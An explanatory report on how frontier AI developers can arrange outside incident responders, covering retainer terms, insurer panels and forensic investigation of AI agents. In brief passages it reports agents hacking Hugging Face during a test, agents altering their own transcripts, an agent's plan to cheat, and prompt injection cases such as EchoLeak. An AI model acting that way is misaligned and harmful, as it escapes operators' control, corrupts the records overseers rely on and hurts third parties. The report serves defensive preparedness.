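# Standing arrangements with outside responders for frontier AI incidents

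## What outside response capacity is and when an AI incident calls for it

Incident response means containing a harmful event in an organisation's computer systems, limiting the damage and restoring normal operation. Many organisations handle routine incidents themselves and bring in outsiders for the rest, such as lawyers, communications advisers, forensic specialists who reconstruct events from logs and copied disks, and sometimes a government team. Outside response capacity is the people, tools and authority from outside an organisation that it can call on in an incident. In a standing arrangement, the organisation and its outside responders agree on terms, contacts and access before anything goes wrong. Cybersecurity has long had such arrangements and an industry that sells them. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes the technical skill of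 containing an incident as still "nascent".

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are the organisations most likely to need that skill. In May 2026 the members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the new risk comes from AI agents. An agent is a system that takes in information from an environment, such as a web browser or a company's files, and acts there on its own to pursue a goal someone has given it. It usually consists of a generative model and software that lets the model run commands, send messages or make payments. An agent can therefore act on its own mistakes, including on other people's machines, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

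### Misuse, theft and loss of control

In a misuse incident, a person uses an AI model to cause harm, or tries to. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a state running offensive cyber operations through several accounts with one AI provider. The model may be working exactly as its developer built it to.

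In theft or compromise, the attacker targets the model. An intruder might copy the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, or might slip corrupted examples into the training data. Raunak and Cihon describe the AI as the object of these incidents and as the subject of incidents of misuse or malfunction.

A control incident can happen without anyone intending harm. According to CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a security test had set off a hack of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Three months later, the US government defined such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's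 term for advanced AI. Under the definition, one or more agents must take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit. The event may happen in development, evaluation or use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.

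The same agencies define a near miss as an event that did not result in a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent that finds a working administrator password during a test and finishes its task without using it would plausibly qualify. The agencies want developers to look into near misses because they can expose weak controls, and developers can do this when no emergency is in progress.

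In the definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act as it did. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the actions as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. The category therefore depends on the cause, which may be unknown on the first day. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the database the assistant consults, a prompt injection, an update to the model, or a weak check on payments. If the firm's standing arrangement covers only one class of incident, the firm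 could be left disputing whether this one is covered while the assistant is still talking to clients.

Even the agencies that issued the joint guidance do not always describe the category in the same words. The NSA's press release on the guidance (2026) describes significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, such as unsanctioned network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the exploitation of vulnerabilities to gain access. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed test would meet the joint definition, but it is doubtful that it would meet the NSA's. The responders' time limit would therefore start at different moments depending on which wording a contract used.

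The joint guidance also distinguishes the source of an incident from its target. NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. This definition treats the information or system as the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent can also move physical machinery, contact strangers or make payments without authorisation, and these are not necessarily cybersecurity incidents.

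In an ordinary breach, the victim holds most of the evidence and hires the responders. When a developer's agent gets into another company's systems, the developer has the record of what the agent did, and the victim has the record of what happened to its machines. Each may hire its own investigators and lawyers, and their interests may diverge early because one may end up suing the other.

### The stages of a response

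NIST used to describe incident response as a cycle in which a specialist team prepared for incidents, detected and analysed them, contained them and recovered, then used a review to improve its preparation. Incidents were relatively rare, and teams usually finished within a day or two. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) reports that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and it spreads the work across the whole organisation. Longer recoveries strengthen the case for outside help, since few companies can take their best engineers off other work for so long.

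The October 2026 guidance keeps the general pattern and sorts its practices for AI developers into five stages. Preparation covers technical limits on what an agent can reach, the means to stop it quickly, criteria for judging severity, and drills. Standing arrangements would fit best in this stage. Detection covers monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. Outsiders can help at this stage too because, as NIST points out, a security provider with many customers may notice an attack before any single customer does.

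During the response stage, developers collect and analyse evidence and shut down the undesired activity. These two jobs can conflict. Some of the most useful evidence about an AI system, such as the text in the model's context when it acted or the contents of the processors' memory, exists only briefly, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that operators rarely save it. They recommend that responders first collect the shortest-lived evidence that they can reach. An outside team that spends its first day negotiating a contract will miss some of this evidence unless the developer's staff have already captured it.

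In the agencies' scheme, recovery means verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. For a control incident, this is harder than restoring a server from a clean backup, because a fresh copy of the same model may do the same thing again. Reporting means informing the affected parties, the government and the public. It comes last in the list, but a developer may have to warn a victim while its engineers are still working out what the agent accessed or changed.

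### Response, reporting and information sharing

People often use the terms information sharing, incident reporting and incident response interchangeably, which can hide a lack of capacity. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates them by purpose and timing. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and it depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law or an agreement usually requires it. Incident response is the coordinated work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time, often with little certainty about the facts.

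A developer can complete the reporting stage in the agencies' guidance flawlessly and still have nobody to contain the agent. The regulator that receives the report may have no team to send. The forum warns against assuming that a duty to report produces an ability to respond. It also argues that reporting deadlines should not assume a finished analysis of causes. The forum's preference for narrow definitions and lenient deadlines is partly self-interested, since its members would have to file the reports, but its distinction between reporting and responding is still valid.

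Sharing information does not replace outside response capacity either. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about flaws in models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member may use this information to improve its own response plans before an incident, but the forum describes no duty to send people to a member in trouble. In slides for the NIST workshop, the forum added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

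### Who the outsiders are, and whom they work for

The forum expects the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams to lead. It also lists outside counsel, forensic and technical consultants who help find the root cause, cybersecurity contractors who assess whether an adversary was involved and, in serious cases, government agencies. It does not list communications advisers. NIST does include public affairs in incident response, because the media sometimes learn of an incident through channels other than the affected organization, and a strategy for dealing with them helps. Cyber insurers already assemble such a group for their customers. In the process *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes, a policyholder calls a hotline, the insurer activates a lawyer from a pre-approved panel, and the lawyer brings in the forensic firm and the public relations consultants.

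How much a frontier developer needs outside responders depends on the type of incident. Model theft is most like the work commercial forensic firms already do, since it involves an intruder, a network and stolen files. In a misuse case, the developer can read the offender's account records, but much of the damage is on victims' systems that it cannot see, so it needs channels to those victims and to the police more than it needs extra engineers. In a control incident, the people who understand the model best work for the developer, and some of them built the controls that failed. Outside responders are useful then partly because they did not build those controls, and partly because they may have skills the developer lacks, such as tracing an agent through another company's network. There is no common threshold for calling in outside help. Under the October guidance, each developer sets its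 own severity criteria, and severity scores are listed as an area for future work.

Outsiders also differ in whom they answer to, which is easier to overlook than their professions. An outside responder works for the organisation in trouble and helps it contain the incident and recover. The organisation can limit by contract what the responder may tell anyone else. An independent investigator establishes what happened and why for people outside the organisation, such as a regulator, the victims or the public, who may need the answer long after the service is running again.

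A coordinator links the parties. *Coordinator*, from CERT/CC, the cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the role as a relay or information broker. It covers the disclosure of software flaws, but an AI incident with many victims would need a similar coordinator to pass a warning from the first victim to the next and to keep the developer, the cloud companies and the authorities working from the same facts.

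People confuse these jobs because one firm could do any of them with the same staff and logs. Job titles do little to distinguish them, since by CERT/CC's definition a computer security incident response team may serve its parent company, a whole country or a paying client. A consultant whom a developer hires to find the root cause is a responder in the sense used here, even if the report is candid, because the developer decides who reads it. An investigator who must also help fix the system ends up assessing their own repairs.

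### Before the event or during it

Frontier developers should expect to need some of this help. Even with safeguards, frontier AI will cause some incidents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, describes current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised. NIST's notice of a report on its May workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists new resources for the readiness of model developers among the agency's areas for future work.

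The Frontier Model Forum says organisations with tested procedures and existing relationships with outside parties respond better than those that build them under pressure. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps cloud customers with incidents, likewise tells organisations to prepare by listing the accounts and keys an AI system uses, tracing its data flows and deciding what they can switch off without halting the business. Both views are plausible, though the forum offers no measurements and Saul speaks for a vendor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes another option, a pool of pre-vetted experts from government or independent organisations whom a company could call in to patch a model or advise on its response.

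The need for access may be the better argument for arranging outside help before an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an external response team that arrives after the incident as their typical example of an investigator who sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Seeing more requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model, and no standard procedure for that disclosure exists. But they define access by what an investigator can obtain in a given case, so an agreement made beforehand could settle which logs an outsider will see, and how soon.

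The same agreement also has drawbacks. Service providers often hold privileged access to a client's systems, and NIST warns that a malicious insider at the provider, or a breach of the provider, then puts the client at risk too. At a frontier developer, that access could extend to the model's weights. Money spent on reserved help may be wasted if the year passes without an incident or if the specialists turn out to be the wrong ones, since unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. An investigator that already depends on the developer for income may also have trouble convincing others of its findings. What does a developer or government gain and lose by engaging responders before an incident rather than after it begins?

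## How a cyber incident retainer works

The commercial form of a standing arrangement is the incident response retainer, a contract that reserves a cybersecurity firm's help. Private companies seldom publish their retainers, but public bodies often have to, so the best evidence on actual terms and prices comes from American states, British councils and a health service. These bodies have more modest needs than a frontier developer, but their contracts probably contain similar clauses.

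### Onboarding and reserved hours

A retainer starts with onboarding, when the responder learns whom to call and what systems it may have to investigate. Verizon's *Appendix E Services Description and Engagement Letter Template* describes this process under a Texas state contract. Verizon writes to a new customer within ten days to arrange a session. It collects contact details, names a liaison from its investigative team and records the countries where the customer may need help. Verizon will not work in a country that is not on that list, which could be a problem for a developer whose AI agent has reached a server abroad. Verizon also helps install up to two software sensors on the customer's network so that investigators can use captured traffic in an emergency.

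Onboarding can be a condition of getting help. In a British public-sector schedule, Contracts Finder's *Incident Response (IR) Retainer*, the supplier holds a workshop on the buyer's systems, past incidents and known weaknesses, and the two sides agree who will deal with the buyer's other IT suppliers. The supplier has no duty to respond until they finish, so a buyer that signs but keeps postponing the workshop is not yet entitled to a response.

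The same schedule lists 21 kinds of response work, from copying disks to reverse engineering malware, and none refers specifically to AI models. "Log data analysis" might cover the record of what an agent did, but a frontier developer would do better to write such work into the contract. It would also do well to use onboarding to settle where the agents' logs are, who can stop a training run, and what an outsider may examine without access to the weights.

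Clients usually pay for some hours in advance. NCC Group's *Service Module Retained Incident Response Services* (2026), the standard terms of a British security firm, combines an annual retainer fee with a fee for a minimum number of prepaid hours. The firm invoices both at signature and need not start work until it has been paid. The British schedule gives the buyer a yearly budget of analyst hours. If the budget runs out, the supplier may stop work, even mid-task, so the recommended reserve is at least 40 hours, or one day's work for a team of five.

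In a no-fee agreement, the client pays nothing until it orders something. Hawaii State Procurement Office's *NASPO ValuePoint Cybersecurity and Information Security Services* (2026) describes one such agreement, negotiated through a purchasing consortium of US states. Hawaii's agencies may buy from four approved contractors or go elsewhere. The agreement sets the security standards a contractor must meet, the minimum experience of its staff and who owns the data. An agency that needs help in a crisis can therefore skip much of the negotiation, but it has not paid anyone to keep a team available.

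### Activation and the response clock

Activation, the step that starts the agreed response time, normally begins with a telephone call. Under the British schedule, an operator takes the first details and an analyst calls back to agree on the task. The supplier then writes up the task with an estimate of the hours, and the buyer confirms in writing. Verizon requires a signed engagement letter before any project, including emergencies.

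The written document, often called a statement of work, sets the tasks, staffing and reports. A template from the US government's purchasing agency, GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, has blanks for the agency's name, the hours of cover and whether help comes remotely or in person. An organisation can easily fill in most of these in advance, but it cannot know the scope. The Hawaii contract therefore lets the agency add or remove services as the real extent of the incident emerges. A clause like this would suit a control incident, whose cause may be unclear at first.

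Advertised response times need careful reading because contracts start and stop the clock at different points. Verizon promises that an investigator will be "in-transit" within 24 hours. That period starts only when the customer has signed the letter and the travel papers are ready, and it ends when the investigator sets off. Hawaii's contractors must be on site within one business day of the request, so they have more time to arrive if the request comes on a Friday night than on a Tuesday.

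| Contract | First call back | Help in person | Unused prepaid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii State Procurement Office | 4 hours | On site within one business day, or as agreed | None prepaid |
| Verizon | 3 hours | Travelling within 24 hours of signature and travel papers | Expire at end of term |
| NCC Group, Bronze | 6 hours | Best endeavours | Convertible to other services for a month |
| NCC Group, Gold | 1 hour | Travelling within 6 hours in its main regions | Convertible to other services for a month |

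Public buyers typically want figures like these. One US state's tender on BidNet Direct calls for a response within four hours for critical incidents and eight for the rest. Lawyers get more time. The Hawaii contract gives the attorney who coordinates a breach response two business days to reply, although it oddly requires the service itself within one.

Providers owe customers little for responding late. If Verizon misses a deadline, the customer receives five extra hours of consulting. NCC Group does not guarantee its response times when one large event hits most of its response clients, which is when a client would have the most trouble finding another responder.

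### Prices, unused hours and liability

In Verizon's price list for the Texas contract, the core package costs $30,225 for twelve months, and hourly rates run from about $322 to $403. The package includes a yearly exercise or assessment, which the customer can swap for up to 40 hours of other work. At those rates, 40 hours would cost roughly $13,000 to $16,000, so about half the fee pays for preparation and the rest for the hotline, the liaison, the sensors and the right to call for help. Monitoring tools can cost far more than the responders. The four numbered options for analysing data from the customer's computers range from about $265,000 to $1.74 million a year.

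Rates for the same category of work vary widely. North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Price List 8010B Cybersecurity Professional Services* sets maximum hourly rates, including travel, for incident readiness and response. For a small public body, 22nd Century Technologies may charge up to $144 an hour and Accenture up to $540. The list gives no measure of quality, so a buyer cannot tell from it whether the more expensive analyst would work fast enough to make up for the higher rate.

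British councils pay sums similar to the Texas fee. The tender-tracking site Stotles lists a twelve-month retainer for Kensington and Chelsea, starting in May 2026, at £40,000, and one for Westminster at £36,000 (*BT484*). Larger or more urgent purchases have cost more. The London Borough of Camden's *Provision of Cyber Incident Response Retainer* (2025) records offers of £80,000 to £100,000 for a retainer that the council bought without an open competition because it judged the need urgent. NHS England (2023) spent £125,000 on additional hours from a certified supplier.

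Clients may lose the hours they do not use. The British schedule allows neither refunds nor carrying over, and Verizon's hours expire with the term. NCC Group gives no refunds either, but the client can exchange leftover hours one for one for services such as security testing or training, provided the two sides schedule the work within a month of the term's end. Hours for subcontracted specialists in industrial systems cannot be exchanged. Arctic Wolf's *Incident Response Retainer* instead covers one whole incident per subscription period and charges by the hour after that. A developer would want to know beforehand whether two escapes by its agents through the same fault count as one incident or two.

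The liability clauses deserve more attention from a frontier developer than the price. NCC Group's client must indemnify the firm against third parties' claims arising from the work, unless the firm's own breach of the agreement directly caused the loss. If responders shut down a service that other businesses depend on, the client would probably have to pay those businesses' claims. The client also authorises NCC Group to work on or remove any equipment that the firm believes an intruder has compromised, which at an AI company could include a machine holding the model weights. Sprintlaw's *Incident Response Retainer Agreements*, guidance from a New Zealand law firm, warns clients about suppliers that exclude indirect losses and cap their liability at a low sum. If a responder leaked a frontier model, a cap near the size of the fee would cover very little of the loss.

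### Insurers' panels

Many organisations do not choose their responder freely, because an insurer pays the bill. The policyholder therefore has little reason to look for a cheap forensic firm, and no time to compare firms. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, studied how insurers deal with this. They interviewed 29 experts, examined 480 partnerships between 24 insurers and response firms, and tested their findings in a workshop with 61 participants. They found that insurers had created a "private ordering" of the market by controlling which firms policyholders use.

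Insurers control which firms may respond by naming a panel of approved firms in the policy. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) drew on 69 interviews to examine how insurers and lawyers influence the technical work of incident response. Böhme's slides on the paper contrast conventional incident response, which starts with planning and monitoring, with "hotline incident response", in which the victim hires a responder only after detecting the attack. He lists onboarding a new provider in the middle of a crisis among the difficulties for forensic firms. Being on an insurer's panel does not ensure that a firm has ever seen the client's systems.

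Policyholders can sometimes turn down the firm that the hotline recommends. *Economics of incident response panels in cyber insurance* (2024) is a theoretical analysis of when they accept the recommendation and why an insurer may want both more efficient and less efficient firms on its panel. The insurer does not know in advance which customers face large losses, and a mixed panel reduces that problem.

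Insurers' panels create two risks for a frontier developer. Insurers assembled them for ransomware and stolen data, so the panels may include few firms that can investigate a model. And if the developer retains a better-suited firm, its insurer may not pay for it. LevelBlue's *Why Traditional Incident Response Retainers Leave CISOs Exposed* describes a client that faced more than a million dollars in unreimbursed costs for this reason, though it is a blog post from a firm that sells retainers and so has an interest in the story. A developer can address this second risk at almost no cost by getting the insurer's written approval before signing the retainer.

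### Does advance engagement save time or money?

The best-known figures on the cost of incidents come from IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put the average breach at $4.44 million worldwide. In the 2026 edition the average rose 12 per cent to $4.99 million, the highest in the report's 21 editions, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That edition is based on interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026, and the American average was $11.5 million.

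Vendors often quote such numbers alongside the price of a retainer. The averages show that breaches are expensive, but not how much of the expense a retainer would have prevented. Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the figures also cannot be used to estimate how likely one is.

Heidi Shey, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies with cyber insurance "fare better in detection, response and recovery", and noted that insurers often provide planning, exercises and a panel of responders. This is a correlation, and responders are only one part of the insurance. The interview studies by Woods and his colleagues explain how hiring responders during a crisis could cause delay, but interviews are a poor way to measure that delay in hours.

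Westminster City Council's *BT418* (2026) records a £99,000 contract for emergency support, which the council signed in December 2025 after a cyber attack. The contract was almost three times the price of the council's retainer, but the two prices are not directly comparable because the retainer paid mainly for the promise of help, while the emergency contract paid for help with an actual attack. A council with a retainer might have used up its hours within days and then paid for more.

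Even a large survey that found lower incident costs among organisations with retainers would not show that retainers reduce costs. A company that pays for a retainer probably also has a competent security team, decent logs and executives who take security seriously, any of which could shorten an incident. Better monitoring also detects more small incidents, which lowers the average cost. Some companies sign a retainer because they have just had a severe breach, which would bias the comparison the other way. An insurer could run a much better test by offering free onboarding to a random half of its policyholders and comparing how long each group took to contain its incidents.

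### An illustrative break-even calculation

Without such a test, a buyer has to rely on its own estimates. The retainer pays for itself when *p* × *h* × *c* exceeds the annual fee, where *p* is the chance of an incident in a year, *h* is the number of hours the retainer would save and *c* is the cost of each hour.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.2, *h* is 24 and *c* is $50,000. The retainer would then save $1.2 million in an incident, and with a one-in-five chance of an incident it would be worth up to $240,000 a year. The $30,225 Texas package would cover its cost if it saved about three hours. If the chance of an incident were only 2 per cent, saving 24 hours would be worth $24,000 a year, which is less than the package's price.

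The hours saved are the hardest of the three to estimate. They are how much longer the incident would have lasted without the retainer, which may be very different from the difference in call-back times. A developer that can stop its own agent in five minutes gains almost nothing in containment from an outsider who calls back in an hour, but the outsider may still save it days in working out what the agent did on someone else's network. The cost per hour also varies, because an hour when an agent is still active or evidence is disappearing costs more than an hour of report writing in the third week. Dividing IBM's average cost by the length of a breach would give the wrong hourly figure, because much of that cost may not depend on speed. The formula also leaves out the benefit of exercises, the staff time that onboarding takes and the risk of giving another firm access.

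A retainer is worth less to the developer when outsiders, such as a company whose servers an agent has entered, bear part of the cost of an incident. If their share is *s*, the retainer is worth *p* × *h* × *c* × (1 − *s*) to the developer. With *s* at 0.8, that value falls from $240,000 to $48,000. At a fee of $100,000, the developer would lose $52,000 a year by signing, while the developer and outsiders together would gain $140,000.

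Lawsuits shift some of the victims' losses to the developer. If victims recovered a quarter of their losses, the developer would bear 40 per cent of the total and value the retainer at $96,000, still just short of the fee. Insurance can also help. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, points out that cyber insurers have an interest in reducing the full range of losses, including damages to third parties. But insurers have reason to reduce only the losses they cover, and a victim who never learns which company's agent was responsible will not make a claim. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore tend to buy too little outside help, especially for control incidents whose damage falls on others.

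### False assurance

Some people who know retainers well think they can make a client less safe, because a signed contract looks like preparedness. LevelBlue describes a security chief who discovered that the prepaid hours had expired six weeks before the intrusion, and an organisation that spent the first eighteen hours of an incident negotiating scope. It also reports clients who used up 100 hours on one mid-sized incident without containing it. LevelBlue is a vendor and tells these anecdotes to sell a different kind of retainer, but they are plausible, because under the published contracts hours expire and work waits for a signature. An executive who thinks the retainer has taken care of the problem may also spend less on logging, leaving responders little to examine.

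LevelBlue recommends using the contract before anything happens, with a defined first ninety days and regular exercises after that. Verizon's yearly options include a simulated emergency of up to four hours for senior executives from each department involved in the response, using a scenario the participants do not know in advance. This is sensible, but the contracts make drills harder to get than the brochures imply. Verizon may postpone the yearly exercise if an emergency comes up. Under the British schedule, only buyers with at least 100 hours a year can use them for readiness work, so the smallest customers, who have the least experience of their own, may get no drills. The supplier also typically asks for four to six weeks' notice and may refuse an exercise that would leave too few hours for a real incident.

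A tabletop discussion also tests the executives more than the contract. A developer would learn more by activating its retainer without warning on a Saturday and timing how long it takes to get an approved statement of work, a named investigator and a readable copy of one agent's logs. If the test takes thirty hours, the assurance was false, but the developer has found out before a real incident and has a better estimate of *h*.

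### What frontier developers disclose

Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. It groups their contents into nine common elements. Eleven of the companies address model weight security, and all twelve address deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, which can include third-party oversight.

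METR's December 2025 survey lists nine elements that the twelve companies' frameworks have in common, and retained incident responders are not among them. Because the list covers only common elements, a single company could have described a retainer in its framework without changing the list. A company could also have added one in 2026, or have one it hasn't disclosed. The list therefore doesn't show whether any of the twelve has a firm on call, how quickly that firm would respond, or whether its contract covers a control incident as well as an intrusion.

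Developers have some reason not to name a responder with access to their systems, since the name would interest an attacker. They could still publish the date of the last unannounced activation, how long it took, and which kinds of incident the contract covers.

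## The technical investigation of an AI incident

Outside responders need to know what evidence to ask for, because an AI incident leaves different traces from a break-in. Microsoft contrasts an AI incident with an ordinary software fault, which an engineer can trace through the code and patch. A model may give a harmful answer to a prompt one day and a harmless one the next, with no line of code to blame. Microsoft adds that most of what makes incident response effective still applies, but the first people on the scene may not realise that they should save prompts. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), staff often detect an AI incident as a cybersecurity incident, and only the analysis of its cause points to the AI.

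### What investigators collect

In an ordinary breach, investigators work largely from disk images, which are exact copies of a machine's storage, and from network logs, which record which machines exchanged data and when. They can take a disk image away, check that nobody has altered it and study it without the owner's help. Little of the evidence about an AI agent is so portable. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the fullest list of what an investigator needs. The main items are these:

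| Evidence | What it helps establish | How it differs from a disk image or network log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which model acted, and how it behaves under the same conditions | Investigators learn little from the stored numbers and have to run the model. The weights are also among the developer's most valuable secrets |
| System prompts | The operator's standing instructions | Short texts that staff may change often, so today's version may not be the one in force at the time |
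| Agent software | What the model saw, and which of its outputs took effect | Ordinary code, and so the closest match to what a disk image holds |
| Tool-call records | What the agent tried to do | A network log shows a connection, while a tool-call record shows the command or payment the agent requested |
| Reasoning traces | What the model wrote while working out its next step | No equivalent, and the text may not match the process that produced the action |
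| Account data | Who gave the instructions, and which accounts belong together | Like other customer records, but with private conversations attached |
| Training records | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Often months older than the incident and too large to copy |

Ezell and his colleagues also want the web pages, emails and documents that the agent read, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. A log of the agent's clicks is hard to interpret without them.

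Investigators should use an agent's reasoning trace as a lead and check it against the tool calls. Traces can be revealing, and in one evaluation an OpenAI agent's trace contained an explicit plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that led to the action.

Several companies may hold parts of this evidence. The developer has the weights and the training records, while a business that builds its own agent on the model usually has the system prompt, the agent software and the logs of its own tools. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes an electricity grid operator whose vendor-supplied AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action after someone has tampered with a source it consults. The response is slow partly because the division of responsibility between vendor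 and operator is unclear. Even if the grid operator's forensic firm copied every disk in the control room, it might not be able to tell which version of the model gave the advice.

### Preserving the evidence and reconstructing events

The investigator first needs someone at the developer who can suspend routine deletion, and a list of where each kind of record is stored. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, tells responders to make forensic copies before they contain the system. The copies include the model weights and the state of any database the model searches. Responders also keep a chain of custody, a record of who handled each item and when, so that later readers can trust the evidence.

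Some containment measures destroy evidence. For an assistant with a memory, the same framework suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would also erase a planted entry that the investigator needs to see. But nobody should let a destructive agent run for another hour to get a clean copy. A developer that can freeze a run with its memory intact can stop the agent and keep the evidence.

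Deletion schedules also limit how long investigators have to obtain records. In 2025, Ezell and his colleagues report, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it. If a victim discovers an intruder who has been in its network for six weeks, the provider may already have deleted its records of the early sessions. If the account had zero retention, the provider never stored them, and investigators have to rely on what the customer and the victim kept. A standing arrangement can at least establish in advance who may order a hold on deletion at any hour.

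After securing the evidence, investigators build a timeline. They match timestamps, user identities and session numbers across the model, the agent software, the databases and the outside services, each of which may keep its own log. In his abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as ephemeral and often unlogged, so the timeline will have gaps, which investigators should mark.

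The surviving records may also be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident, found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations it saw were small, but they mean that investigators need to compare an agent's own transcript with records the agent could not reach, such as the logs of the network provider or of the company it broke into. Conventional forensic skills are very useful for this.

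One agent's transcript can be extremely long, and a large incident can involve hundreds of agents, so investigators use AI models to read the logs. METR described the AI agents it used for this as "often-unreliable". Such agents can overlook an event or report one that never happened. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker may also target AI forensic tools, and advises running them in an isolated environment. For example, an attacker might plant commands in a log that the model reading it then obeys.

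Investigators who use an AI reader to search logs can measure some of its unreliability. If they insert twenty known examples into the logs and the AI reader finds eighteen, it probably misses at least a tenth of similar events, since real events may be harder to spot than planted ones. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reader marked as harmless.

### Re-running the model

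Next, investigators try to reproduce the event. They need the same model version, the prompts, the agent software, the settings that control randomness and a copy of the environment. At the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that forensics on AI agents fails unless the operator captured these details, which he calls a "reproducibility envelope", before the incident. By the time investigators begin, the web page may have changed and the victim may have repaired its server. They then have to build a substitute environment, in which the model may behave differently.

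The Coalition for Secure AI tells operators to keep the raw outputs rather than rely on generating them again, because outputs vary even under identical conditions. An investigator can still learn how often the behaviour occurs by restarting the agent many times from the step just before the harmful action and counting the results.

A few failed attempts to reproduce a harmful step prove little. If an agent takes the step in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, an investigator would have a 37 per cent chance of not seeing it in 100 runs, and would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Those 300 runs are cheap if each is a single answer from a chatbot, but if each is a day of autonomous work on a simulated network, they could cost more than many of the retainers that public bodies buy.

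### Human instruction or uninstructed action

To tell a misuse incident from a control incident, investigators read everything the model received before it acted, including the operator's system prompt, the user's requests and any text from web pages, emails or tools. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says companies should anticipate difficulty distinguishing malicious activity from unexpected outcomes.

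Re-runs can help to settle the matter. Suppose an agent made an unauthorised payment after reading an email that contained an odd sentence. The investigators restart it fifty times with the email as it was and fifty times without the sentence. If it pays in 40 runs with the sentence and in one without, the email was probably an attack. If it pays in about half the runs either way, the sentence made little difference and the investigators should look elsewhere. (These numbers are invented, and real results will often be less clear.)

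The hardest cases involve vague instructions. A user who tells an agent to finish a job "whatever it takes" has not asked it to break into another company's systems, but has not explicitly forbidden it. Missing records make these cases harder. If the provider kept only part of a session, investigators cannot rule out an instruction in the missing part, so they should report "no instruction found" and state what share of the record they could read.

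### Finding the root cause

A root-cause investigation examines why the incident was possible. Ezell and his colleagues group the causes into system factors (such as training data or a badly written system prompt), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page or a tool with too many privileges), and cognitive errors (such as overlooking an important input). The term "cognitive errors" describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. One incident may have causes in all three groups, and each cause has its own remedy, which often has to be applied by a different company.

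The paper applies the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Outsiders could tell from the public advisories that the filters had failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs. Investigators would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the records of changes to Copilot's defences to decide between them.

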